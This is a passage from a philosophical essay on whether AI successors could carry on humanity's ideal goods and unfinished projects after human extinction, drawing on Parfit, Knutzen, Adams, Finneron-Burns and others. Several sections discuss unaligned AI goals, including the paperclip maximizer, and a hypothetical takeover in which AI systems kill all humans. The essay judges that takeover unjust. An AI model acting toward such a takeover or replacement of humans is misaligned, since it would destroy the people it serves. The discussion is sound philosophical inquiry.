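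AI systems could probably help most with the parts of ethics that resemble mathematics. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that several plausible conditions on a theory of population, of the kind Parfit wanted Theory X to satisfy, cannot all be met. A system that can settle the invariant subspace problem could presumably find many more such conflicts and check the proofs in Lean. But a proof that conditions conflict does not show which one to give up, and moral philosophers disagree about that.

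Parfit hoped that agreement in ethics would eventually answer the moral sceptics, but agreement among AI successors might be much weaker evidence. If a million copies of one system all reject the same condition, that is little more evidence than one copy rejecting it. Agreement among systems with different designs and training would be better evidence, unless they had all learned their ethics from the same human books.

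### A just community without us

The other half of moral progress is an actual community that is wholly just. A correct written theory of justice would be an advance in ethics, but it would not create such a community. A just community needs members who could be treated unjustly. If AI successors have no interests, their society would be just only in the trivial sense that no one in it could be wronged.

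Successors might have interests and still have little use for justice. David Hume thought that rules of justice are useful only because people are not generous enough to share everything and there is not enough for everyone to have all they want. A population of copies that all wanted the same outcome and never competed would have no conflicts to resolve fairly. It seems odd to describe this as success in humanity's long struggle for a just world, since the copies would have removed the reason for the struggle. Successors that had different aims and still lived together fairly would have a much better claim to have achieved what Parfit described.

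How successors came to power also matters more for justice than for science or art. Carlo Gesualdo had his wife and her lover killed in 1590, but the murders do not make his madrigals worse as music, and singers still perform them. If AI systems killed everyone and then proved a great theorem, the theorem would still be great. But it would be hard to call a community wholly just if it began by killing all humans.

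Many countries also began in conquest, and we do not conclude that they can never become just. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992) that changed circumstances can make an arrangement just even though it began with a wrong. This defense usually rests partly on later generations, who did nothing wrong themselves and have to live somewhere. AI successors might not have later generations, because software need not die, so those who benefited from the killing could be the ones who carried it out. There would also be no survivors to compensate. The successors could still treat each other fairly from then on, but that would fall short of "wholly just".

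A peaceful handover would avoid that wrong but might involve another. If people owned and exploited conscious AI systems before dying out, the successors would be the victims of the founding injustice. Their later freedom would then be a real moral advance, as the abolition of slavery was, though humans might deserve little credit for it.

### Whether successors would want the ideal goods

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He also argued that systems with very different final goals would share some intermediate goals, including better technology and better knowledge of the world. So a system that wanted only to make paper clips would have a reason to learn physics but much less reason to write music. It might want fair rules for dealing with rivals strong enough to hurt it, but not for dealing with the helpless.

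Science done purely as a means would probably still cover many subjects, because nobody can tell in advance which knowledge will be useful. The mathematician G. H. Hardy boasted in 1940 that he had never done anything "useful", but his field, number theory, later became a foundation of modern cryptography. A sensible AI whose only goal was to make paper clips would therefore investigate many things with no obvious connection to them. But it would pursue a question only while the likely benefit justified the resources required, and it would have little reason to continue once its technology was close to the best possible. It would never have much reason to find out who built Stonehenge, or to simplify a proof that a checker had already accepted.

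Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the question of AI successors' motives early, in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). He separates whether an AI system deserves moral concern from whether we should be glad for it to take our place. Many people, he writes, feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, because they imagine these descendants as children who will spread through the universe and do some "weird-AI-analog of art". Christiano thinks it would be just as accurate to compare AI systems to corporations and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit, though he considers neither comparison very good. He argues that we cannot assume the successors would be interested in anything we would recognize as worthwhile, and he treats whether they would be as an open and important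 question.

Nate Soares gave a more pessimistic answer in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). He argues that the hope that strange new minds will flourish in their own way expresses a generous human value, which an AI system will not share just because it is intelligent. Yudkowsky had made a related point in *Value is Fragile* (2009) with the example of boredom. A mind that shared nearly all our values but never became bored might find one excellent experience and replay it forever, and its art might consist of a single masterpiece.

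These arguments are strongest for systems whose goals have nothing to do with ours. Today's AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people praise theorems, poems and fair laws, and are then trained to be helpful, so one would expect them to keep some of our interests. In tests that Anthropic described in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, two copies of the model talked to each other without a task. They nearly always soon turned to philosophical questions about consciousness and their own existence, which gives some reason to hope that successors would do philosophy. But after about 30 turns most of the conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, and many ended in emojis or blank messages, which weakens that hope. The model is old, and a conversation shows little about what a system would do with a planet's resources. Still, similar experiments with more time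 and real resources would be more relevant to Parfit's argument than another AI record in mathematics.

It would be unfair to require successors to care only about the ideal goods, because people don't either. In *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* (2023), Matthew Barnett points out that AI systems that did what people want would mostly serve ordinary wants, which are not especially noble. The world spends roughly 2% of its income on research and development, mostly for practical ends. If successors had an economy a thousand times as large as ours and spent a hundredth of our share on research, they would still spend ten times as much as we do. So a weak interest in science or art might be enough if it lasted.

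Competition could prevent AI successors from continuing to pursue art and science. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom questions whether art, philosophy and scientific discovery would remain useful to those who engage in them. Humans enjoy these activities partly because they helped our ancestors survive or attract mates, for example by showing off talent. Successors could instead judge each other's abilities by inspecting code. If successors that spent 1% of their resources on music grew 1% more slowly each year than those that spent nothing, the ratio of their resources to the others' would fall to about 1/23,000 of its original value after 1,000 years. They could avoid this by agreeing to limit competition, but only if enough of them cared about music, or something like it, while they still had the power to enforce the agreement.

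## Achievements as the completion of human projects

The future could be full of great achievements even if nobody finishes anything that people have begun. Parfit's believers in ideal goods would not object to such a future, since they care about how great the achievements are. Other philosophers think it also matters whether humanity finishes the projects it has started, and that extinction would be bad partly because it would leave them unfinished.

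### Bennett's story and Adams's project

Jonathan Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, did not count lost happiness as a reason against extinction. He thought that creating a miserable child is wrong because an actual person will then be miserable, whereas a happy child whom nobody creates is never an actual person. His rule, which McMahan (1981) quotes and criticizes in *Problems of Population Theory*, is that whether we must do something depends only on the welfare of the people who would exist if we did not do it. If everyone stopped having children, the loneliness of the last generation in old age would therefore count, but the happiness of the billions who were never born would not.

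Bennett still wanted humanity to go on. He wrote that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because it had been an exciting story and some of its long-term endeavours were not yet complete. According to Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* (2023), Bennett also raised the possibility of a duty to finish important business, but ultimately treated his attitude as a personal preference. If it is only a preference, someone who finds human history dull or appalling has no reason to share it.

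McMahan thinks the rule fails because, like similar theories, it cannot explain what is wrong with policies that damage the distant future. Explaining this was one of the tasks Parfit set for Theory X. If McMahan is right, lost happiness may be a reason against extinction after all. The thought about the story does not depend on the rule, so it would still hold, but Bennett would need it less.

Robert Adams takes the idea more seriously as ethics in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (1989), his review of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit concludes that our reasons for acting should become more impersonal. Adams doubts that we can rank whole futures as better or worse when different people, in different numbers, would live in them. He prefers to start from a commitment to "the future of humanity as a vast project", or a network of overlapping projects, that people generally share. This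 project includes the hope for a more just and peaceful society, the search for scientific and philosophical understanding, the arts, particular cultural traditions, and people's interest in their grandchildren's lives.

Adams thinks Parfit pays too much attention to the quality of life at particular moments and too little to how people come to live that way. A lexicographer who has spent twenty years on a dictionary could wake up tomorrow with no interest in words and enjoy the rest of her life just as much, but she would not now regard that as an equally good continuation. Adams holds that the shape of human history, and its connection with the present and the past, can matter in the same way.

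Adams also disagrees with Bennett about whether this is optional. He says that we owe the human project some loyalty, and that we would owe it respect even if we were visitors from another planet who had some understanding of it. He leaves the argument for this to another paper, but the remark about visitors is still important because they could not respect the project for being their own. They would have to see something valuable in it.

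### Culture that builds on itself

Bennett and Adams gave the idea only a few pages, and Knutzen has worked it out in the most detail. He begins by contrasting humans with chimpanzees, which will probably live in 200 years much as they do now, whereas nobody can say how people will live then. Human beings have existed for roughly 300,000 years and farmed for about 12,000, but they have known about relativity and quantum mechanics for only about a century. Such change is possible because people learn from earlier generations and add to what they learn. Extinction in the near future would therefore stop a process that has only recently sped up.

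Developing a culture is different from preserving it. Many people would regret extinction because it would destroy things they love, and Samuel Scheffler's account of the loss appeals to such attachments, which concern preservation. But a civilization could preserve everything we love without developing any further. For a million years people could perform the same Bach cantatas and teach the same physics without adding to either. Knutzen thinks something important would be missing from that future. He quotes the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, who wrote in 1767 that other animals reach all the perfection open to them within a single life, while human beings "build in every subsequent age on the foundations formerly laid".

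Older writers on progress often assumed that it was guaranteed, or that Europe was leading everyone else towards it. Knutzen rejects both assumptions. His view requires only that further development would be good and has a reasonable chance of happening. Someone who expected the future to be mostly war and tyranny could accept this view and still think that, all things considered, it would be better for human history to end.

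### Why justice is not a reason to continue

Knutzen then divides humanity's goals into moral and nonmoral ones. In his sense, nonmoral goods such as knowledge, friendship and beauty make life worth living, while moral goods such as fairness and freedom from exploitation ensure that people living together meet basic standards of decency. He argues that only nonmoral goods explain why humanity should continue. Although feeding the hungry may be more urgent than launching another space probe, preventing hunger is not a reason to keep humanity going, since nobody is hungry in an empty world. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason.

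Bernard Williams drew a similar distinction for individuals in 1973. We have some desires, such as the desire not to be in pain, only on the condition that we stay alive, so they give us little reason to do so. Others, which he called categorical, can give us a reason to stay alive, as the desire to finish a novel might for a man deciding whether to go on living.

If this is right, moral progress is not among the ideal goods whose loss would make extinction bad. Knutzen would say that if there is a future, we have reason to make it just, but that justice gives us no reason to ensure there is one. Adams, by contrast, includes the aspiration for a more just society in the human project.

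Knutzen's argument is convincing for goods that consist mainly in the absence of something bad. If justice required only that nobody exploit anybody, extinction would achieve it at once. But people who hope for a just world usually also hope that billions of strangers will learn to govern themselves together as equals, which nobody has ever managed. This looks like a collective accomplishment in its own right, and an empty world would not contain it. So moral progress may belong partly on each side of his distinction.

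### Science, art and the finish line

The theory's central distinction is between projects people can complete and activities they can only continue. Knutzen calls a project telic if it has a goal that people can make progress toward. His main example is science, whose goal is the systematic understanding of nature. We do not know how far science can go, because nature may not be fully comprehensible or our minds may be too limited, but we can tell that we are closer to that goal than people were in 1600.

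Art is much harder to describe this way. Knutzen repeats the story that Picasso, after visiting the painted cave at Lascaux, said "We have learned nothing in twelve thousand years." We can ask whether it would be good for people to keep making art, but it makes little sense to ask whether it would be good to complete it. Knutzen allows that art might serve another process that does have a goal, such as a better understanding of human nature.

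Individual works of art can be unfinished. When Antoni Gaudí took over the Sagrada Família in Barcelona in 1883, he did not expect to see it completed, and he left models for later builders to follow. Human extinction during construction would have left the church without most of its towers, which seems a pity of the kind Bennett had in mind. But such projects are rare in art. Most of the music and painting that people will make in the next thousand years will not complete anything that exists now.

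Extinction can threaten two kinds of value, which Knutzen calls perpetuation-value and progress-value. Happiness, friendship and art have perpetuation-value, which people can sustain without limit. Science also has progress-value, because each discovery can bring people closer to a goal worth reaching for its own sake. Being halfway up a mountain does not by itself give a climber a reason to continue, and people who had counted half of the world's grains of sand would have no reason to count the rest.

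This condition protects the view from the obvious objection that it repeats the mistake of a gambler who keeps playing because he has already lost so much. But if understanding nature is worth achieving anyway, it is unclear what difference it makes that people have already begun. Knutzen's answer is based partly on how people share an achievement across generations.

### The relay race

Knutzen sees no reason why people who share an achievement must be alive at the same time. In a relay race, only one runner crosses the finish line, but the whole team wins. Many human achievements are shared in this way. One astronaut was the first to set foot on the moon, but the achievement also belonged to the engineers who had built the rocket. Knutzen imagines a relay race that lasts for several lifetimes. The early runners are dead by the end, yet they are just as vital to the victory as the last runner,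 and they share in it.

Edmond Halley predicted in 1705 that a comet seen in 1682 would return around the end of 1758. He died in 1742, and Johann Georg Palitzsch, a German farmer and amateur astronomer, saw the comet on Christmas night of 1758. The sighting completed what Halley had begun. If humanity had died out in 1750, the comet would still have returned, but nobody would have found out that Halley was right.

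The comparison with a relay works less well for people who did not know they were contributing to a shared project. Babylonian priests recorded eclipses because they took them for omens. Greek astronomers later used the records, and modern scientists have used them to measure how the Earth's rotation is slowing. The priests made an essential contribution to a project they had not heard of and might not have cared about. Knutzen says that people earn a share in an achievement through "appropriate participation". It is not obvious that reading omens qualifies. If it does not, much of early science had fewer participants, in Knutzen's sense, than its results suggest.

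Knutzen puts little weight on anyone's personal contribution. He thinks it would be strangely narcissistic to care about humanity's future achievements mainly because of one's own tiny part in them, and someone who has contributed nothing can still hope that science succeeds. He also does not treat humanity as a being with interests of its own. A runner can want her team to win without believing that the team is anything more than its members. He cares that some future human beings continue humanity's projects, whoever they are. He leaves aside whether an AI could do this for them.

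Another complication is that humanity does not work as one team. For most of its history, science was open only to privileged people in a limited range of cultures, and they sometimes pursued it at the expense of other people's worthwhile projects. Knutzen replies that interrupting a project can be bad even if not everyone shares it, and that science now appeals very widely. He accepts that valuable projects can conflict, and treats how to handle those conflicts as a separate question of justice.

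### Meaning without extra welfare

Knutzen thinks that scientific progress matters not only because it makes people better off, but also because it would make humanity's future more meaningful. He distinguishes a future that contains many meaningful lives from a future that is meaningful as a whole. Suppose that in a million years culture stops developing because of physical limits. People might still have friends, study quantum mechanics and paint, and their lives might be as meaningful as ours, but human history would no longer progress.

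Knutzen distinguishes meaning from welfare. He thinks the prospect of finding a unified theory of the physical forces would be meaningful even if finding it made no one better off. He then compares a longer future with little cultural development to a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full cultural potential, with the same average welfare in both. If 200 billion people live in the longer future and 100 billion in the shorter one, the longer future contains twice as much total welfare. It seems natural to call the shorter one more meaningful, and it does not seem foolish to prefer it. He also describes the reverse case, in which the more meaningful future is the longer one and has far fewer people at a time.

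These cases show that meaning and welfare differ. They are weaker evidence that meaning gives anyone a reason to act, because a person could recognize the difference and still choose by welfare alone. Knutzen claims only that there is some reason to choose the more meaningful future, and he accepts that welfare might almost always outweigh it. A perfectionist who had never thought about meaning would also prefer the shorter future, because it contains greater achievements. We therefore need cases in which the achievements are equally great to see what the idea of unfinished business adds to the ideal goods.

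### More achievements or finished projects

Suppose that people could either complete their understanding of nature with ten more great discoveries, or forget science entirely and make twelve equally great discoveries in a new subject that they will never complete. Parfit's believers in ideal goods have no reason to prefer the ten. If they count every achievement, they will prefer the twelve, and if they care only about the single highest achievement, they will be indifferent. Knutzen's unfinished-business view gives a reason to prefer the ten, because they would complete a long and valuable effort and the twelve would not. He says explicitly that his view is not that more future accomplishments would be good.

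In practice the two aims would often coincide. A completed theory of nature might be a greater achievement than any of its parts, in which case Parfit's believers would also want people to complete it. The aims differ most clearly over long periods. Parfit represents the next billion years as a single day, and if people complete their present projects in 10,000 years, they will finish within the first second. This view would then support surviving that second but not the rest of the day, so it could hardly explain why Parfit thought so much depended on the length of the future.

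Knutzen regards this limit as a distinctive feature of the value he describes. The value of finishing a project is bounded, and it depends on what people did earlier. Happiness has no natural end point, and on a theory that counts only happiness, the order of events does not matter. Such a theory would rank a universe with one enormous generation above one with a trillion generations if the first contained more total happiness.

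It is less clear that the total value of finishing humanity's projects is bounded. Knutzen allows that people may add new projects. If people begin one worthwhile project every century, and each takes two centuries to complete, there will always be something to finish, and the reasons to survive will never run out. But such a world is very close to one with more and more achievements. The contrast with Parfit's passage is sharpest if we count only the projects already under way.

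The view also implies that the badness of extinction varies oddly over time. Suppose for simplicity that only completing science matters, and that this is worth 100. While humanity has a 5% chance of ever completing it, the expected loss from extinction is 5. When the chance has risen to 95%, the expected loss is 95, and on the day after completion it is zero. Knutzen also values progress short of completion, so on his view the loss would fall less suddenly, but it would still fall to zero.

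### A pattern that nobody sees

Knutzen raises an objection to his own proposal. Suppose people could pass lights from one to another around the world, forming a pattern that would look beautiful from space. If nobody would ever see the pattern and taking part did nothing for anyone, there would be no point in making it. A history in which projects are completed may also seem to be only a pretty pattern, spread across time instead of space, if it does not make anyone's life better.

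He answers that anyone who finds such a history pointless for that reason assumes that only welfare matters, which he denies. He also points out several differences: the projects pursue genuine values, people achieve things together through them, taking part gives meaning to individual lives, and people can understand the projects and care about them.

These differences are real, but most of them concern what happens to people along the way, and the objection was about the pattern. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, is a closer test of that objection. About a hundred mathematicians wrote it in several hundred articles totaling more than 10,000 pages, and possibly nobody has read all of them. In that respect, the proof is a little like the chain of lights, with each person holding one part of something that no one sees. But some of the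 mathematicians have since spent decades writing a shorter proof, partly because they feared that understanding of the first one would die with the people who had produced it. They seem to have cared more about whether somebody would understand the proof than about finishing it.

Knutzen's reply is therefore strongest when the people who finish a project can understand the result. His description of the goal of science as comprehension of nature also suggests this. But then much of the value lies in what those last people know. Earlier contributors make the knowledge a shared achievement, and if it weren't shared, it might be worth somewhat less but would still be worth having.

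### Humanity before its projects and after them

If people had never taken on any telic projects, or had finished every worthwhile one, the unfinished-business view would give no reason to think extinction bad. Knutzen admits that many readers will find this very implausible. He replies that extinction can be bad for several reasons, and that this view is meant to explain one of them.

That is a reasonable reply about a humanity that has finished its projects. Its extinction could still be bad because happiness, friendship and art would otherwise have continued. A humanity that never began those projects is more troubling for someone who cares about ideal goods. If our ancestors had died out 100,000 years ago, there would have been no science. It is hard to believe both that science is now worth continuing partly because we have begun it and that its absence would have involved no loss of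 the same kind. Parfit's believers can easily explain that loss.

Perhaps we have two different reactions here. We regret that, in the case of the early extinction, something good never existed. If we imagine an extinction next year, we may also feel that something has gone wrong with a story we know. Knutzen has identified this second reaction and given a plausible account of what it is about. But his view does not explain our regret about science never existing, which seems to be the larger of the two.

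### Meaning in a life and meaning in history

Knutzen leaves open whether the concept of meaning makes sense for humanity's history, since philosophers normally apply it to individual lives. In a 2025 reply, the philosopher Michal Masny argues that if collective meaning works like meaning in a life, it gives us different reasons from the ones Knutzen describes.

It is easy to find places where they might differ. Knutzen relies on Susan Wolf, who thinks that a person whose life is already meaningful enough may have no self-interested reason to want more meaning. If a history is like a life, humanity may already have done enough. It has discovered evolution and eradicated smallpox, and those will always have happened. Completing physics would be welcome, but our history would not be meaningless without it. We might therefore have little reason of this kind to keep going for another thousand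 years.

A life can also be very meaningful when its main project is unfinished. Charles Darwin died in 1882 without knowing how heredity works, and the explanation he had proposed was wrong. Hardly anyone would say that this made his life much less meaningful. If that meaning depended on sharing in the success of the later biologists who filled the gap, people would have had to withhold judgement on his life until Mendel's work was rediscovered in 1900, which would have been strange.

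Much of what gives an individual life meaning, such as raising children, friendship and playing the piano, is not telic, because it does not aim at completion. If the same is true of humanity, art and cultural traditions could make its history meaningful simply by continuing, and we would have reasons to keep them up as well as reasons to complete science. The view would then be closer to that of Adams, who describes the quest for knowledge as "potentially endless" and whose commitment to humanity's future therefore does not depend on completing anything.

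The meaning of my life matters to me in a special way, and a stranger has much less reason to promote it. Knutzen holds that humanity is not a being with a life of its own. If so, the meaning of history matters to nobody in that special way, and each of us is more like the stranger. Knutzen could reply that he never intended so close a comparison between history and a life, and that by a meaningful future he means only one in which people make progress in valuable projects. But then the importance of meaning in our own lives supports his view less.

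### Debts to the dead

In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard base their reason on the sacrifices people have made for posterity. They call their proposal the Unfinished Business Account, but it is quite different from Knutzen's. Suppose someone makes a great sacrifice beyond her duty, and reasonably judges that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good. On their account, the other person wrongs her if he then fails to promote that good.

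Kaczmarek and Beard's main example is a liver transplant. Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, and shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael, even though Michael never made him promise anything. Kaczmarek and Beard think that people who let humanity die out would treat earlier generations somewhat as Jeff treated Michael.

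Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objects that "realizing the benefits of a sacrifice" is ambiguous. She also argues that betraying a trust requires an earlier agreement, and we have none with the dead. On her view, if I give my neighbours a million dollars hoping they will save it for their children's education, and they buy a new kitchen, they have not betrayed me. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that the neighbours have betrayed a kind of trust, though perhaps with an adequate excuse. By trust, they mean expecting people to respond to the moral reasons that a sacrifice creates, which doesn't require an agreement.

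In a case Adams discusses, a woman promises her conservative father-in-law that she will never consent to giving the family's land to the peasants. Years after his death, she and her husband have become liberals and want to give the land away. Adams thinks she should still feel an obligation from which nobody alive can release her, although the good of giving away the land may override it. So the dead can perhaps have claims on us, though other considerations can outweigh them. The obligation would presumably be weaker without a promise, and most people who made sacrifices for posterity received no promise from anyone.

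Kaczmarek and Beard say that sacrifices are worthwhile by degrees, with no cut-off, and that it is always better to make a sacrifice more worthwhile. During the siege of Leningrad in the Second World War, several botanists starved to death while guarding a large collection of seeds that they could have eaten. Plant breeders used the collection after the war, and every good harvest that resulted has made the botanists' deaths somewhat more worthwhile. On this account, unlike Knutzen's, the task of making a sacrifice worthwhile is never finished. To keep the debt from taking over our lives, Kaczmarek and Beard add that its strength depends on how worthwhile the sacrifice would be without our help, how much we would have to give up to help, and how well helping fits what we are already inclined to do.

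Finneron-Burns also objects that Kaczmarek and Beard's argument assumes that people benefit from coming into existence, which many philosophers deny. Kaczmarek and Beard do assume that existing can be good for someone, though not better for her than never existing. In support, they cite Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, Soviet officers who helped to prevent nuclear war. Most people alive today would never have been born if such a war had happened, so averting it did not make them better off. Their gratitude to the two officers still does not seem misplaced. However, they might just be glad that there was no war, without thinking that anyone had done them a favour, so the example is suggestive at most.

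Knutzen says he is quite sceptical of using backward-looking reasons to explain what is bad about extinction. He says little about why, beyond noting that their status is controversial, but makes clear that his own view does not need them. His view and these reasons do seem independent. Science would still be unfinished if nobody had sacrificed anything for it, and people have made enormous sacrifices for projects that nobody should finish, such as empires.

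The appeal to sacrifice also depends on a prior judgment that future achievements are worth having. Kaczmarek and Beard suggest that people can recognize how great some future goods would be, that this can inspire them to make sacrifices, and that extinction would then wrong them. Someone who doubts that achievements matter once nobody benefits from them would have to conclude that people who died for the sake of future science were partly mistaken about what they were dying for. It is not clear that we would then owe it to them to carry on.

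## Whether AI successors could belong to humanity's history

Knutzen wants later people to continue humanity's projects, but he leaves aside whether an AI could do this in their place. Anyone who thinks achievements count only if they are ours has to answer that question. For example, if AI systems complete physics a thousand years after the last human dies, it is unclear whether that would be our achievement or somebody else's.

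The answer depends partly on who "we" are, and philosophers who write about extinction use very different definitions.

### Definitions that include successors

Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which is not limited to any one species. He explained in 2013 that he saw no reason to think the biological concept of a species corresponds to what we have reason to value. In his view, if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, that need not be bad at all.

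In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons. If we "somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents", he wants the word "humanity" to include them.

Bostrom's and Ord's definitions of humanity both include a kind AI system that people built, but they agree on little else. If octopuses evolved intelligence long after we were gone, they would be humanity by Bostrom's definition but not by Ord's, since we would not have given rise to them. A highly intelligent AI system that could not respond to moral reasons would also count for Bostrom but not for Ord. Bostrom could still call its takeover an existential catastrophe, because he uses that term for the loss of a desirable future even when intelligent life survives.

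Both philosophers wrote their definitions to identify which futures are worth protecting. The definitions do that reasonably well, but they are less useful for deciding whose history a future belongs to. The octopuses might never dig up any human object, and it would be strange to say that their first symphony continued our music just because they composed it on the same planet.

### Human bodies

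Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’* (2024), quotes both definitions and rejects the idea that machines could carry humanity on. She begins with the dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings and tests it with several cases. In one, the Stupid Virus, an infection destroys everyone's ability to reason. People go on living and having children, but they can no longer use complex language, make art or discover anything. She thinks humanity would end even though humans survived. She adds that Parfit's believers in ideal goods should not prefer this outcome to extinction, since the achievements end either way.

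That is nearly right. The victims' descendants would have up to a billion years to evolve reason again, so a believer in ideal goods has some reason, though perhaps not much, to prefer the virus.

She also thinks humanity would be over if a catastrophe left a single couple who could barely keep themselves alive, or if everyone on Earth led a wretched life. These cases suggest that humanity consists at least partly in what humans can do. But if it consisted only in that, uploaded minds or conscious AI systems could continue humanity without any humans, and she suspects that many people would not accept this. She therefore defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. She concludes that a future in which other kinds of minds carried on after us would be no better than extinction.

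The condition about flourishing has an odd result. If a world government made every life wretched for a century and then collapsed, and people recovered, her definition would imply that humanity had gone extinct and then come back. It seems more natural to say that humanity had lived through a terrible century.

The condition about bodies matters more for AI successors, but Finneron-Burns's cases don't support it. In the virus case and the wretched world, human bodies survive and something else is lost, so these cases can show only that bodies are not enough. Testing whether bodies are necessary requires a case that removes them and keeps everything else, as uploading would. She accepts that anyone who still insists on bodies in such a case owes an explanation. Following Bernard Williams, she answers that it matters to us that our own species does science and art, even though it may make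 no difference to the cosmos who does them.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, the philosopher Andrea Sauchelli objects that we would need a good enough reason for such kinship to matter before it could guide practical choices. Kinship also doesn't single out beings with human bodies. If a woman's mother had become an upload and still remembered teaching her to swim, the daughter would presumably feel closer to the upload than to a stranger with a human body. Finneron-Burns herself remarks that most people who study existential risk would not mind if *Homo sapiens* evolved into another species of *Homo*, which she takes as a sign that the species is not really what people care about.

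Even if her definition is correct, her conclusion that machine civilization is no better than extinction does not follow. The definition implies that humanity would have ended in both outcomes, but not that the outcomes are equally bad. Similarly, knowing that two orchestras have disbanded does not settle whether anyone still plays their music. Her conclusion also requires the claim that nothing in a world without humans could make it better than an empty one, and the kinship that people feel is hardly enough to establish that claim.

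In 2017 she had argued that a voluntary and painless extinction would not be wrong. Her conclusion that such a future would be no better than extinction therefore does not imply that we would be wrong to bring it about.

### Being one of us

Sauchelli asks what kind of thing each of us is. Animalism holds that we are living organisms of a certain species, so a digital AI system could never be one of us, however much it knew about us or cared for us. The psychological approach holds that we are minds, and that a person continues to exist through some continuity of memories, plans, character or consciousness. Whether an AI system could be one of us then depends on what minds require. It could not if consciousness needs living tissue, but if the right organization of a computer is enough, some AI systems might be what Sauchelli calls our "exceptionally gifted brethren".

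Writers on existential risk usually want "us" to include our distant descendants and exclude dangerous machines, which makes "us" difficult to define. Sauchelli considers a definition that covers *Homo sapiens* and any other organisms suitably related to it, such as descendants of a new species who can still speak some of our languages and appreciate our books. The definition faces a problem if the environment deteriorates so badly that people gradually replace everything except their upper brains or nervous systems with artificial parts. An animalist would have to say that we had died out, even if the replacement succeeded completely and everyone resumed their normal lives. Sauchelli suspects that few people who worry about extinction would agree, and thinks the psychological approach suits them better.

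Sauchelli doesn't choose between the two theories, but doubts that current AI systems are some of us, mainly because it is unclear whether digital machines could have our kind of consciousness.

Neither theory settles whose history a piece of work belongs to. If being one of us means being a mind with the right sort of continuity over time, then a conscious alien with memories and plans would seem to qualify, even if its civilization had never heard of ours. Conversely, the space probe Voyager 1 is not one of us on any theory, but it is plainly part of human history, and will remain so if it drifts past another star after we are gone.

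A successor could therefore continue our history without being one of us, and being like us would not be enough to continue it. Its work might be connected with ours because we made it, because our culture taught it what it knows, or because it has the memories and character of particular people. It might also take up our projects as its own, or acknowledge what it owes us.

### Mind children and artificial heirs

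The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known statement of the view that descent and upbringing are enough to make AI successors part of humanity's history. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described intelligent machines as the offspring of human minds. He expected them to grow up and seek their own fortunes while humanity faded away like an aged parent. He thought little need be lost, because the machines would be able to remember almost everything about us.

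Descent alone is a very weak connection. Plastic waste descends from us in the sense that we made it, and so would an AI system that turned everything into paper clips. Descent is a weak connection between human beings too. Finneron-Burns uses Johann Frick's case of a future in which each generation of people knows nothing of the one before and starts over. Everyone in that future would have human ancestors, but Frick thinks much of what we mean by humanity would be gone.

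The comparison with children therefore has to depend mostly on upbringing, where it is more persuasive. An adopted child shares no recent ancestors with her parents but can still carry on the family's language, jokes and business. Today's AI systems learn from our writing in a somewhat similar way. But upbringing ties a successor to us only if it affects what the successor values. An AI system that studied our chemistry only to make better paper clips would have had a human education, but its work would be unrelated to anything people cared about.

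Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose deliberately preparing humanoid robots as humanity's heirs. In their scenario, people do this while a slow disaster, such as irreversible climate change or a series of incurable viruses, makes the Earth uninhabitable for us. Some robots would succeed particular people, an idea taken from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother hopes that a robot will learn to imitate her sick daughter well enough to replace her. Engineers would give each of these robots many of its human's memories, as stories, images, sounds and smells, and would work out the person's character from her past. Other robots would succeed nobody in particular and would start from general knowledge and typical human experiences.

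Since there would probably not be enough robots for everyone, somebody would have to choose whom to copy and which traits to pass on. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest leaving the choice to a machine-learning algorithm, because people would never agree. They hope for heirs who are rational, averse to harming others and inclined to appreciate everything humans appreciate. They also hope these heirs will have a society like ours, with as few of its flaws as possible.

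AI successors probably could not both lack our flaws and appreciate all of our culture, because much of what humans appreciate is about those flaws. The *Iliad* begins with a man's rage over an insult, and heirs without any aggression might find it a puzzling record of bad decisions. The more we improve our heirs, the less of our culture they may understand from their own experience. This is not a decisive objection to improving them, since few parents try to pass on their bad temper to preserve a family tradition.

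The philosopher Walter Glannon asked whether such beings would be categorically different from us. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) reply in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* that this is uncertain. They cite a study by Mei and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 took a personality test and played games that measure trust, fairness and cooperation. Its results closely resembled those of people from many countries. But resembling the members of a group does not make something a member. In the sixteenth century, Arnaud du Tilh passed himself off as a missing French villager, Martin Guerre, for about three years without becoming him. The chatbot's resemblance to us is better explained by its having learned from what people wrote than by imposture, so the likeness is at least evidence of where it came from.

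Most of these heirs would probably not be conscious, and Lavazza and Vilaça accept that much of the value of human life would then be lost. They think some of that value would remain, partly because the robots would be continuous with us and partly because they might later restart life from chemicals and speed up its evolution until beings like us existed again.

That possibility creates a problem for Finneron-Burns. If the robots succeeded after a million years, the new people would have human bodies, and once they had reason, culture and flourishing, they would be humanity by her definition. Suppose the robots also taught them Greek, calculus and the songs of Schubert. The robots would have kept all of this going for a million years, and the new people would have learned of us only from them. It is hard to believe that human history stopped when we died, resumed when the new people learned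 to read, and never included the robots who taught them.

### Survival without identity

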